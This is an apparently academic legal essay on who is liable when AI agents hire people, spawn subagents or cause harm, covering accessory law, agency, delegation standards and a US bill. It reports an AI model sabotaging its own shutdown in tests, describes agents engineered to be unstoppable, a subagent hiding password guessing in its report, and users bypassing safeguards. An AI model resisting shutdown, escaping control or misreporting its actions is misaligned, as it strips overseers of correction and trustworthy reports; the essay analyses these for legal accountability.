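A tasker is a person hired, often online, to do a job set by an AI agent. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where agents advertise such jobs. In February 2026 an agent asked for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30. The site is opaque and some users call it a scam, so it shows that agents can hire people but not that they often do. An agent with a payment card and the right logins can also hire people through ordinary freelancing platforms.

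Krook is mainly worried that an agent could divide a criminal plan into errands that look harmless. In his example, a user bypasses an agent's safeguards and has it prepare a violent attack. The agent asks one person to do some shopping, another to make a booking and a third to do some research. Each errand is lawful, and a person who does only one of them can't see the plan.

Taskers who know nothing of the crime are innocent, like the wife who passed on the poisoned apple. To be accessories, taskers must know the essential facts that make the act a crime, a rule Krook takes from *Johnson v Youden* (1950). They need not know every detail. In *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), a man guided a carload of terrorists to a pub without knowing whether they would use guns or a bomb. The House of Lords upheld his conviction because the bombing they attempted was one of the crimes he had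 expected.

Many taskers would fall between these positions because they suspect something and prefer not to ask. Suspicion alone is not knowledge, but wilful blindness can count as knowledge. High pay for a ten-minute delivery would make most people curious, but accepting it proves little about what they knew. A tasker who is fairly sure that the parcel is stolen, and tells the agent not to say where it came from, is much closer to guilt.

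Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a person who moves criminal money commits money laundering even if they only suspect its origin. Krook argues that taskers may come to owe a new duty of care, and gives the example of a tasker who accepts a huge transfer without checking it. Accepting that transfer is already a serious crime if the money is criminal and the tasker had suspicions.

A tasker who knows about the crime cannot escape responsibility by saying that the agent was persuasive. In 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail with a crossbow that he meant to use against the Queen. He had told a chatbot about his plan, and it had replied that the plan was "very wise". The judge accepted that the chatbot's encouragement had played a part but still sentenced him to nine years.

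The launcher's liability also depends on what the tasker knew. As with the servant and the poison, a launcher who wanted the crime is its perpetrator if the tasker was innocent, but only an accessory if the tasker knew. If the launcher wanted nothing unlawful, the tasker's guilt counts against holding the launcher responsible. For example, if the shop's agent hires a courier who decides to steal the parcel, the theft is the courier's free, deliberate and informed act, so the owner has not caused it.

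### Krook's five scenarios

Krook uses five scenarios to test who would be liable under criminal law. In the first, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people (taskers) to register a company and organise meetings. In the second, the user wants a crime, such as a bank robbery, and bypasses the agent's safeguards. In the third, the user hides their identity. In the fourth, several users instruct an agent and nobody is in charge. In the fifth, agents direct other agents and taskers in separate branches, like the cells of a terrorist organisation.

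| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Tasker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agent | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| Criminal user | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Unknown user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Many agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

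Krook's count of one liable, ten conditional and nine not liable does not quite match these answers. They contain one "yes", eight conditional answers, eight "no", two "unlikely" and one "very unlikely". His totals match only if the two "unlikely" answers count as conditional and the "very unlikely" one as not liable.

The AI agent accounts for five of the "no" answers. Of the 15 answers about the other parties, only three are "no": the innocent user and the developer in the first scenario, and the hidden user in the third. The hidden user should not be a "no", because someone who orders a crime is guilty whether or not the police can find them. Krook has found a problem of detection, which changing the rules on guilt would not solve.

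The tally also doesn't show how often crimes would go unpunished, because the 15 outcomes are not equally likely and one guilty person is enough for a prosecution. The more useful rows are those in which everyone might be innocent, which could happen in the first row if the taskers know nothing and in the fifth if the user is innocent as well. Both are real gaps for crimes that require a guilty mind. The same gap protects the owner in variant B, where fewer people are involved.

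The fourth row is less of a problem than it looks, because users who agree to commit a crime are guilty of conspiracy even if the crime never happens. In *R v Jackson* (1985), friends of a man on trial for burglary agreed to shoot him in the leg if he was convicted, hoping that he would get a lighter sentence. They were guilty of conspiracy even though he might have been acquitted. Users who type into the same agent without agreeing on anything are not conspirators, and a court would have to judge each by what they wanted and knew.

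### Helping with a crime that never happens

Krook also claims that if the user gets help with the bank robbery and then abandons the plan, the taskers would be immune, because accessories become liable only if the crime goes ahead. He makes an exception for those who encouraged the user. This was broadly the position in England until 2008, and the 2006 Law Commission report he cites recommended changing it.

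In the Serious Crime Act 2007, Parliament made encouraging or assisting a crime an offence in its own right, with effect from October 2008. Under section 49, it does not matter whether anyone goes on to commit that crime. Section 44 covers people who do something capable of encouraging or assisting an offence and intend it to have that effect. Merely foreseeing that effect is not enough, according to the Act's official explanatory notes. Section 45 covers people who have no such intention but believe that the offence will happen and that their act will help. Under section 46, a helper who believes that at least one of several offences will happen need not know which.

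Suppose an agent hires a tasker to teach its user to pick locks, and the user tells the tasker that the lessons are for a burglary. The tasker only wants the fee, so section 44 probably does not apply. But a tasker who believes the user and gives the lesson anyway has committed the section 45 offence, even if the user then abandons the burglary. The maximum sentence is the same as for the burglary. A tasker who thought the burglary was only possible would not be guilty, because section 45 requires a belief that it will happen.

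Section 50 gives helpers a defence if they prove that they acted reasonably. Courts must consider factors including the seriousness of the offence and the helper's purpose, so a tasker who briefly went along with the plan in order to gather evidence for the police might have this defence.

Krook's first scenario is harder. The user is innocent, but a tasker realises that the agent is building a pyramid scheme and carries on helping. A tasker who runs the scheme personally can be its perpetrator, but one who only books the meeting rooms cannot be an accessory, because the agent cannot commit an offence. Section 47 might solve this, because it lets the prosecution prove the necessary fault by showing that the helper would have had a guilty mind if they had done the act themselves. That wording suits help given to an innocent person, and a court could extend it to help given to software. This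 would close part of Krook's gap without new legislation, but only for people who knew what they were helping.

### Subagents in the law of agency

Suppose the company hires a marketing firm, which passes the work to a freelancer. In civil law, under section 3.15 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the freelancer is a subagent, a person appointed by an agent to do work that the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The marketing firm can appoint a subagent only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so. The software subagent in variant D is not a subagent in this sense because it is not a person.

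If the appointment is valid, the freelancer is an agent of both the marketing firm and the company. Deals the freelancer makes within their authority can bind the company, and the marketing firm is responsible to the company for the freelancer's conduct. English law also normally requires permission to delegate, although a subagent there usually has a contract only with whoever appointed them.

This rule does not cover an AI agent that hires a tasker, because the agent is not a person and cannot be the middle link. The Restatement's commentary treats programs as instruments of their users, so the tasker is in effect dealing directly with the launcher, who may never have heard of the tasker. The launcher probably owes the tasker's fee. If the tasker was a bad choice, the launcher can at most blame the developer, since there is no marketing firm in the middle.

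The launcher would not necessarily have to pay for everything the tasker does wrong. Most taskers would be independent contractors, and neither English nor American law normally makes a customer vicariously liable for a contractor's wrongs. The victim would have to show that the launcher was careless, perhaps by letting the agent hire anyone for any job without checks.

Roman law had to deal with intermediaries whom nobody could sue. As Mukherjee and Chang recount, an enslaved person could trade using a fund called a *peculium*. The master was fully liable for deals the master had ordered. For other deals connected with the fund, the master was liable only up to its value. A similar rule for AI agents would make launchers fully liable for what they ordered, and otherwise liable only up to the amount they had entrusted to the agent. Their liability would be predictable and easy to insure.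 But a launcher who gave an agent £200 and a full set of logins would risk only £200, even though the agent could do far more damage with the logins than with the money. Any such cap would have to reflect the agent's access as well as its budget.

### The Operational Agency Graph

Mukherjee and Chang propose the Operational Agency Graph for tracing responsibility through longer chains. Its nodes are the people, organisations and AI systems involved, and its edges represent the influence of one node on another, weighted by its strength. An AI system's pursuit of goals stands in for intent, its predictions for foresight and its safety features for the standard of care. A court would use the graph to trace the harm back to the humans and divide the blame among them.

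Mukherjee and Chang's running example starts with a user who asks an agent called CreatorBot for "a comprehensive report on market trends". CreatorBot designs and launches several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Mukherjee and Chang argue that everyone involved can then argue against liability under American copyright law. The user gave a general instruction, did not know about the copying and could not supervise it, while the developer can say that the product has many lawful uses. They underestimate the user's ability to supervise, since someone who can restrict which websites an agent visits, read its log and switch it off has considerable control over it.

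A court applying the graph to this case would start with the copying. The ScraperBots' logs might show that they had processed notices that the material was proprietary and copied it anyway, which bears on foresight. CreatorBot's instructions might have been to collect everything they could find, which bears on intent. If CreatorBot had no check for copyright, the edge leading back to the developer would gain weight. If it had one and the user had switched it off, more of the weight would move to the user. The edge to a user who had typed one sentence and changed no settings would have a low weight, though not necessarily zero.

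This is useful because lawyers must say which choice by which person they blame, and they can then see what records to ask for. The weights are harder to defend, because they are judgments that look like measurements on a diagram. Suppose the damages are $100,000, and one expert gives the user's influence a weight of 0.2 and the developer's 0.8. A second expert reads the same logs and gives each of them 0.5. The user would owe $20,000 under the first expert's weights and $50,000 under the second's, and no further reading of the logs could show which expert was right.

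The graph can still be useful if its weights depend on judgment, because judges already divide damages that way. An English judge who finds two people liable for the same damage can order each to contribute a just and equitable amount, and gives reasons that the losing side can challenge on appeal. A weight that came with similar reasons would be acceptable. It would still have to separate influence from fault, because a person can greatly influence an outcome without doing anything wrong. The weights would have no use in a criminal trial, because a verdict cannot divide guilt into percentages.

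### Handing a task to another owner's agent

All the chains so far lead back to one launch, but agents also deal with agents that other people have launched. Suppose the shop's agent asks a data firm's agent for a list of people who have recently bought kettles. That agent, which the firm launched months ago to answer such requests, breaks into the rival's database and sends back the list. Neither owner wanted this or knew about it.

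Krook says that when a chain includes agents from several companies, it becomes difficult to single out one developer as responsible. The same is true of launchers, but the law does not need to hold only one responsible, because two people can cause the same harm.

The data firm is primarily responsible for the break-in because its launch provided the access. It decided which systems its agent could reach, and it could have read the log or stopped the agent. The shop owner could do none of this. The shop's launch is still a but-for cause, but asking a supplier for a list of customers does not normally make the buyer responsible for how the supplier gets it. The data firm's agent was doing the firm's work when it selected a database, just as the officer in *Pinkstone* was working for the police.

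The answer could change if the shop's agent had asked for the rival's own customer list by midnight, because a break-in would then have been a fairly predictable response. The data firm's agent cannot make a free choice in the legal sense, so its decision would not break the chain, and the people who launched the two agents would both be responsible for the harm. An owner who wanted the list taken would be guilty of a break-in by somebody else's agent, just as Pinkstone was responsible for a delivery by somebody else's airline.

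The shop's agent might also have falsely claimed that the rival had agreed to share its data. The data firm would then have a better excuse, but only if a careful firm would have believed the message. The data firm probably should not have believed it. A firm whose agent can enter other people's systems ought to require proof of permission from the system's owner, and a stranger's agent is a poor source of that proof.

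The hardest cases are those in which each agent works acceptably alone. Krook cites research by Australia's Gradient Institute on how agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. The shop's agent might reject every list with fewer than 10,000 names, while the data firm's agent keeps looking for new sources until the customer is satisfied. Either rule is harmless if the other agent is more flexible, but together they push the data firm's agent towards sources it should not use. Both owners can still truthfully say that their agent passed its tests.

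A criminal court could not convict either owner of hacking. A civil court should ask whether a reasonable owner would have let an agent negotiate with strangers' agents without a limit on attempts or a person to check unusual results. If both owners were careless and the rival has a claim that covers its loss, the court could treat the owners like the two waste plants in the taskforce's example and hold both liable. The owners would then argue about their shares, and the wording of a single request could decide who pays more. Each owner therefore has good reason to keep every message its agent exchanges with another owner's agent.

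## Agents that create subagents

The data firm's agent had its own owner, but in variant D both agents belong to the shop. The shop's owner launched an agent, which started a subagent to do part of the task, and the subagent broke into the rival's database. No person wrote the subagent's instructions for that part of the task, and the owner may not have known the subagent existed.

### How one agent starts another

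Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for people who build agents on its model Claude, explains that Claude decides on its own when to start a subagent and how many to start. The main agent writes the subagent's instructions for the job. Some subagents also have a system prompt that a person wrote in advance, but Claude can always use a built-in general-purpose subagent that needs no setup.

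A new subagent normally receives the job description and certain project files, but not the main agent's system prompt, earlier messages or results. The exception is a "fork", which copies the whole conversation so far. If the shop owner began the session by typing "never log in to anyone else's site", a normal subagent would have that rule only if the main agent repeated it. If the owner had put the rule in the project's instruction file, most subagents would load it automatically. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes two built-in research subagents that skip the file to save time and money, though neither can edit files.

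Subagents inherit access more reliably than they inherit instructions. Unless someone lists the tools a subagent may use, it inherits every tool available to subagents, and the built-in kinds also inherit the permissions of the conversation that started them. In a competing product from Cognition, an AI coding company, a foreground subagent asks the user to approve its actions, while a background subagent uses the permissions the user has already granted. An owner who approves a tool for the main agent may therefore also be approving it for subagents created later.

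The main agent receives only the subagent's final message, and may summarise even that before the owner reads it. A subagent could try 40 passwords and return one line that reports 9,000 kettle buyers and doesn't mention the passwords. The software keeps the subagent's full transcript in a separate file, but an owner who doesn't know there was a subagent won't think to look for it.

By default, Anthropic's software lets up to 20 subagents run at once, in up to three layers below the main agent, and sets no spending limit. Another feature coordinates dozens to hundreds of agents from a script. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) mentions a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 subagents by itself.

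Launchers can change these limits or disable subagents altogether. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, and the company's standard set-up for that model includes an instruction not to start subagents unless asked. Anthropic warns that this instruction only steers the model, and recommends also setting the numerical limits because the software enforces them. A shop owner who buys a finished sales assistant may never see these settings, since the firm that built it will have chosen them.

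### One launch, 781 agents

Suppose an owner raises the depth limit to four layers and every agent above the last layer starts five others. The launch produces 5 agents in the first layer, 25 in the second, 125 in the third and 625 in the fourth, for a total of 781 including the original agent. Under the default limit of 20, they could not all run at once.

Suppose also, for illustration, that each hand-off preserves the owner's limits 98% of the time, and that a limit never returns once an agent has dropped it. A fourth-level agent is four hand-offs from the original, so the chance that its limits have survived is 0.98^4, or about 92.2%. About 49 of the 625 agents would then be working without the owner's limits.

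The number of agents without limits depends heavily on depth. With the default three layers, the last level would have 125 agents, and only about 7 of them would lack the limits. With four layers, the losses would also cluster, because a failure in any of the first five hand-offs would remove the limits from all 125 last-level agents below it. The chance of at least one such failure is nearly 10%, so about one in ten launches would leave at least 125 agents without limits, while most would leave fewer than the average of 49.

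Making each hand-off 99.9% reliable would reduce the expected number of agents missing the rule about other people's sites from 49 to between two and three. As with a single agent, restricting the account itself is safer, because even if all 625 agents lost the rule, they still could not reach the rival's records through the shop's login.

With 780 hand-offs, each 98% reliable, at least one failure is almost certain, so an owner should not assume that a rule typed once will govern the whole launch. The calculation does not predict 49 crimes, because an agent without its limits may still do nothing unlawful.

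### Whether the launcher is more remote

The owner's lawyer in variant D would argue that the owner launched one agent and a different one broke in. Mukherjee and Chang consider this a serious argument, and write that systems of many agents turn a responsibility gap into an "accountability chasm".

Distance alone does not break a chain of causation. Catherine Michael was guilty even though the laudanum reached her baby through two other people, and so was Robert Morris, even though the damage came from later copies of his worm. The main agent's decision to start a subagent and the subagent's decision to enter the database are not free acts in the legal sense, either separately or together.

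The power to create subagents is better treated as part of the launch. The owner gave the main agent a set of tools, and one of those tools started other agents, just as another sent emails. If the agent's use of that tool made the owner less responsible in law, a developer could protect every customer from liability by building an agent that handed each risky step to a subagent.

The subagent can still affect how much the owner was at fault. If the seller never disclosed that its product creates subagents, a reasonable owner might not have expected a rule they had typed to disappear halfway through the task. That owner also deserves more sympathy than one who set no rule. But someone who raised the depth limit to four after reading Anthropic's guide would find it hard to claim surprise at a fourth-level agent.

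The result on a charge of unauthorised access is the same as with a single agent, because the offence depends on what the owner intended and knew.

### Three rules for descendants

A legislature that wanted a clearer rule for civil claims could make launchers liable for all the agents that result from a launch, only for those acting within the authorised task, or only for those whose conduct the launcher could have foreseen or stopped. The choice changes who pays in some fairly ordinary cases.

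| What the subagent did | All descendants | Authorised task only | Foreseeable or stoppable only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into the rival's database | Owner answers | Owner does not answer | Depends on what a reasonable owner would have expected or prevented |
| Invented a discount in an email to the shop's customers | Owner answers | Owner probably answers | Owner answers |
| Kept sending emails for months after the sale ended | Owner answers | Owner probably does not answer | Owner answers if a simple step would have stopped it |
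| Caused harm after a thief copied it and launched the copy | Owner answers | Owner does not answer | Owner normally does not answer |

The easiest rule to apply makes owners responsible for every agent descended from their own. The rival would not have to show which of the 781 agents broke in, and owners could not reduce their responsibility by adding layers of subagents. But descent has no natural end, so the rule would also cover the thief's copy. Although that copy has the same instructions and memory as the owner's agent, the thief chose to launch it. The rule would need an exception for a new launch by someone acting freely and knowingly. Even with that exception, a careful owner would be responsible for harm caused by a flaw that no expert had known about.

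The authorised-task rule follows the law of agency and works best for contracts. A supplier who receives an order from a subagent can ask what the subagent had authority to buy. The rule would excuse nearly everyone who launches an agent from responsibility for wrongs against strangers, because an authorised task rarely includes breaking into a database. Courts would also have to decide where a task such as "double my sales" ends.

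Limiting responsibility to what the launcher could have foreseen or stopped comes closest to the present law of negligence. "Stopped" should mean stopped by a reasonable step, because any launcher could have prevented all harm by not launching the agent. One such step is allowing only one layer of subagents, which takes a single setting in Anthropic's software. A court should also consider whether the launcher could have stopped the agents at any point from the launch onwards. Otherwise, a launcher who deliberately gave up control would be less likely to be held responsible than one who kept it.

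This option is the fairest of the three for most launchers. Holding a launcher responsible for all descendant agents is easier to justify when the launcher is a business that gives its agents wide access and can insure against the results. The same reasons support strict liability in those cases.

Owners can also set some of these limits in advance. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for access-control software, describes several forms of delegation. One allows authority to pass down only a fixed number of levels. Another makes authority expire at a set time, so the subagent that kept emailing after the sale would have lost its access to the account. A third requires approval from several people. The proposal restricts access to resources because constraining everything an agent might do is much harder.

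### Which AI did it?

Any rule that depends on a particular agent's conduct requires someone to identify that agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate how hard this can be with a story set in 2030. A man's Claude app offers to speed up his home internet, and he accepts. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a network service built on another company's model, and works with a group of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the man's network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

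The three scholars separate two tasks. "Thin" identity means tying each act of an AI system to the human behind it, so that a court can consider whether that person did anything wrong. It resembles the rules that require banks to identify their customers. "Thick" identity means dividing AI systems into distinct, lasting units, each with its own coherent goals. The scholars want this so that the law can penalise the AI system itself where no human could reasonably have prevented the harm.

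Identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrate the need for thick identity. If Anna takes the blame whenever Betty misbehaves, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But if the twins care only that one of them succeeds, the law has to punish both. Seventeen copies of Claude could resemble either case, depending on their goals, which outsiders cannot observe directly.

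Their solution is the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A public registry would record its human owners, and the AI system in charge would sign the A-corp's acts with a secret digital key. That system could give others "tokens" with narrower powers, such as inspecting network settings without changing them, or spending up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check each token before dealing with an agent. The scholars think the law should eventually require capable agents to work through A-corps, and require businesses to check their credentials.

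The A-corp is also meant to produce thick identity without anyone having to look inside the models. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and a court can take both from an A-corp that does harm. The system holding the key would therefore share broad powers only with systems that have the same goals. An A-corp that shared them carelessly would waste its assets and fail, so over time the surviving A-corps would be those that behaved like single agents.

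This theory depends on AI systems responding to the threat of losing money. The scholars have built an online simulation of models adapting to legal penalties, and point to tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Although the tests show that some models behave differently when shutdown threatens their task, they don't show that damages would have a similar effect. If it took many failed A-corps to produce a few well-behaved ones, the people injured by the failures might also go unpaid.

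The A-corp has a more serious gap in a case like variant D. According to its inventors, an A-corp has legally acted only if it has presented its certificate. That rule suits a purchase or a loan, but an agent that guesses a password has no reason to present one. To cover the break-in, the law would also have to attribute acts done without a certificate to an A-corp, using ordinary evidence such as server logs and payment records.

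Limited liability is another problem, because under the proposal owners would normally lose only what they had put into the A-corp. Like a cap based on the Roman *peculium*, this limit doesn't account for the damage an agent can do with its logins. The three scholars reply that courts could reach owners who put in too little money, and that they are willing to abandon limited liability if it works badly. American courts sometimes make owners pay in such cases, but English courts very rarely do, so England would need to require a minimum contribution or insurance.

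### Agents that copy or merge

If the agent in charge of an A-corp copies itself along with its secret key, both copies can sign, and the registry cannot tell them apart. This hardly matters for thin identity, because either signature leads to the same owner, who would answer for both. Nobody could prove which copy made a particular decision, but the rival can be paid without that proof.

A copy without the key cannot access the A-corp's money. Arbel and his colleagues compare stored copies of model files to DNA in a test tube, because the files are harmless until someone runs them. They expect companies that sell computing power to prefer registered customers, whom they can sue for unpaid bills. That would deter honest sellers from serving unregistered copies, but a thief who already owns suitable computers can run the copy at home.

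Responsibility is harder to assign when agents merge. Suppose the shop's agent and the data firm's agent pool their memories, plan together and use only the data firm's key to buy a stolen list. The data firm's A-corp would be responsible for the purchase, and the shop's would appear to have done nothing, even if its agent came up with most of the plan. Two owners who expected trouble could arrange for the poorer A-corp to sign every risky deal. A court would have to consider what each owner contributed, not just whose A-corp signed, as it would with two human businesses.

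Shared agents are also harder to stop. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called VERA in which several launchers can authorise the same agent. If one of them withdraws, the agent keeps its access as long as another independent authorisation remains. This prevents one customer from cutting off the others, but it also means that if the shop owner tells the agent to stop, that might end only the shop's share of the agent's authority. After that, the owner should normally no longer be responsible for what the agent does, unless it is still carrying out a plan the owner began.

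### Agents that outlast their task

Most forgotten agents are easy to deal with because they stop when a login expires or a bill goes unpaid. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as one that can keep itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, without continuing human involvement. Once such an agent earns enough to cover computing, storage and online services, it will continue even if the launcher closes every account.

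*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) explains how someone could put such an agent beyond anyone's control. The agent holds its money in a cryptocurrency wallet. Its private key and model are kept in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the company running the machine cannot inspect or alter. The computers belong to volunteers around the world, who receive digital tokens in return, so no single company can switch the agent off.

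On a platform called Spore.fun, AI agents already create new agents, and each new agent issues a digital token to fund itself. According to Hu and Rong, even the person who deployed an agent there cannot shut it down alone. They also describe Truth Terminal, an AI account on social media that received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its supporters launched a cryptocurrency that was briefly worth $1 billion. An agent with an audience can evidently attract money, though speculative gifts are less dependable than income from customers.

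The agents in the Hugging Face breach were not of this kind. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* says they did not copy their own model files or try to obtain replacement computing power. The article predicts that truly sovereign agents will appear sooner or later.

Hu and Rong argue that responsibility for such an agent spreads across its designers, the people who supply the computers, those who govern the underlying protocols and those who buy its tokens. Their later paper, *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (2026), says that every major framework for governing AI assumes that somebody identifiable can be made to comply, and calls the absence of such a person a "governance vacuum". This fairly describes the problem facing a regulator who wants to stop the agent today, but it is less convincing as an account of who was responsible for creating the situation.

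The person who launched the agent chose a system that would make it impossible to recall. That person cannot later take the reasonable steps that the court in *White v Ridley* required of a smuggler who changed his mind. A duty to intervene, like the squatter's in *Miller*, would also achieve nothing, because the launcher can no longer do anything. The court should therefore focus on the launch. Launching an agent that nobody can stop, with money and the power to create other agents, is unreasonable in almost any case where the person realises that it might do harm.

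The same reasoning applies to later generations of subagents. A launcher who uses a platform designed for agents to create more agents can hardly call those generations unforeseeable. But the kind of harm they cause becomes harder to foresee, especially after years of changes that no human chose. At some point a court might find that the launcher's contribution was no longer a legal cause of the harm, as it can find that an old wound did not legally cause a later death.

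The main gap in holding launchers responsible appears when the launcher is dead, penniless or unknown. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes a hypothetical last stage in which an agent owns property, names its heirs and inherits from itself. Making such an agent a legal person would give a victim someone to sue, but it would also confirm the agent's right to keep its property. An A-corp could help if every seller of computing power required registration. The volunteer networks that Hu and Rong describe are the sellers least likely to require it, because they exist partly so that nobody has to ask permission.

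### Tracing an act back to a launch

Investigators can often trace an agent through its internet address, the account that paid for it and the company that hosted the model. This works less well once several firms' agents have handled the same job. Much of the work on a more direct method stems from *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, which proposed giving an identifier to each instance (each separate running copy) and not just to the model. The identifier would lead to information about the instance's properties, its relationships with other instances and any earlier incidents. A website could then treat one shop's agent differently from others running on the same model.

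An identifier reveals little about what an agent is permitted to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) therefore argues that outsiders should be able to check whether they are dealing with an AI agent, which human user it acts for, and whether that user gave it permission for the specific action.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common system for logging in to websites, shows how to record a chain of delegations. Suppose the owner lets the main agent read the mailing list, send emails and browse the web, and the main agent lets a subagent browse. The record has one entry for each hand-off, which lists who delegated authority, who received it, when, what it covers and which service vouched for the hand-off.

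A website receiving the subagent's request would check the record from the beginning. The recipient in the first entry must be the delegator in the second, so nobody can insert a stranger. The entries must be in time order. No entry may grant more than the delegator had, so the subagent's permission to browse is valid, but permission to make payments would not be. The website can also reject a chain that is too long. If the proposal were widely adopted, many of the lost limits in the 781-agent example would matter less, because the website would enforce the owner's permissions whatever the subagent's instructions contained.

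Payments need a further check on the subagents' combined spending. Suppose the owner sets a total limit of £200 and five subagents each try to spend £200 in the same second. If the shop's system compares each payment separately with the limit, it could approve £1,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving each amount against the total before releasing a single-use credential. It also describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's authorisation is a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, so a mandate for 40 kettles could not be used to buy 4,000.

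These systems do not yet work together. *AI Identity*, a review published in April 2026, found no standard ready for everyday use that lets every server along a chain of agents verify how authority passed from the original human to each agent. It reports that a project on software and AI identity at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identified the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to use by large businesses. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* warns that agents could end up with compatible protocols but no shared model of accountability.

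### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as a bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. The bill is before a Senate committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The draft mainly concerns competition. It would require large online platforms to admit agents that consumers choose, so an Amazon customer could shop with an independent agent. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, notes that the draft covers platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers.

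One provision of the draft addresses subagents fairly directly. It would bar an agent from passing on a user's authority without the user's "express, specific, and revocable consent", according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act* (2026). Biometric Update, a news site, reports that this covers transfers to another company, agent or AI system, and that any authorised recipient would owe the user the same duties. Those duties include taking ordinary care and avoiding reasonably foreseeable harm to the user.

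A subagent started automatically, with inherited permissions, could breach that provision. Asking the owner to approve each of 780 hand-offs would be impractical, so developers would probably ask once, with wording such as "this agent may start others to search for products". It is uncertain whether that is specific enough. Even a general request would tell the owner that subagents exist, which would weaken any later claim that one came as a surprise.

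The draft also requires agents to keep real-time records of what they do for the user and to hand them over. Warner's office describes an exception for when the user has already told the agent to delete them. The exception protects privacy, but it could let a launcher destroy the best evidence of what the launch caused. An English judge could draw an inference against an owner who did so, and Congress could narrow the exception to records that no injured person is likely to need.

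The bill would do little for the rival, because its duties mostly protect the user, and the rival is a stranger whose database is not a large online platform. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authority, or when an agent can legally bind its user. NIST would identify or develop standards for verifying agents and their permissions. This may be the most useful part of the bill for victims, since a common record would help them identify whom to sue.

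### What the records can prove

A valid signature proves that someone used a particular key to approve particular permissions at a recorded time. If the earlier entries are also valid, an investigator can trace the authority from the subagent to the main agent and then to the owner's account. The record can also show that the owner granted access to the mailing list but not to payments, which would help the owner if the agent found another way to spend money.

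The record does not prove who launched the agent. A thief with the owner's key can produce a flawless record, and an employee may have used a shared account. The record also does not prove that an act was lawful, even if the act fell within the permission. For example, a subagent with broad permission to browse the web could visit the rival's login page and try a common password. The record won't show whether the main agent passed on the owner's rule against this unless it includes the instructions sent between agents.

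It is harder to establish why an agent acted than what it did. Goodman writes that reliable explanations of why an agent did something are not currently available, and that when many agents have interacted, investigators may be unable to trace a bad outcome to one of them. A model's explanation can read well without describing what led to the act. Courts should give more weight to what an agent read, what permissions it had and what it did next than to its explanation.

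A missing record proves little by itself, because the agent may have run outside any identification system or an intruder may have removed the log. If the rival's server shows that the attack came from the shop's rented computer during the owner's session, that may be enough for a civil claim even without a signed chain. In a criminal trial, a message sent to a colleague ten minutes before the launch could be better evidence of what the owner wanted than signed entries for all 780 hand-offs.

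## Dividing responsibility between launcher and developer

Even a complete record of all 780 hand-offs would not show how to divide the blame and the financial liability between the shop owner and the firm that built the agent. The owner chose the agent's goal and access, while the developer trained the model, set its safeguards and sold it for unsupervised work. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether either can fairly be held responsible for what such an agent does, and legislators in Britain and the United States have begun to decide which of them is responsible.

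### The responsibility gap and its critics

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. He started from a principle most people accept, that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to make it behave differently. Somebody normally has that control over an ordinary machine. A driver is responsible for steering into a wall, and the manufacturer is responsible if it built the steering badly. But a learning machine keeps changing in use, so its manufacturer cannot predict what it will learn, and its operator has no way to read what it has learned. Matthias concluded that neither had enough control to be responsible. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would face harms that existing ideas of responsibility could not cover.

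He is right that neither the owner nor the developer in variant B could have predicted which database the agent would enter. But people can control a danger without predicting exactly what it will do. A beekeeper does not know which neighbour the bees will sting, but decides how many hives to keep and how close to the fence to put them. Similarly, the shop owner decided whether the agent had a web browser, and the developer decided whether it would ask permission before using a login it had found.

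Daniel Tigard argued that the gap is illusory in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). In his view, writers find one because they treat responsibility as a single thing with strict conditions, whereas people hold each other responsible in several ways, some of which still apply when a machine causes harm. Peter Königs asked in 2022 why anyone should worry about such gaps even if they exist. Most people accept that nobody is responsible when lightning burns down a barn. The comparison is weak for agents, because people launch them deliberately, hoping to benefit.

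### Accepting responsibility before the launch

Another reply is that somebody could close the gap by volunteering to take responsibility. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed this in 2015 for autonomous weapons. Before the weapon went into action, a senior commander would accept blame and punishment for whatever it did. A software company could copy the idea by having launchers tick a box labelled "I accept responsibility for everything this agent does."

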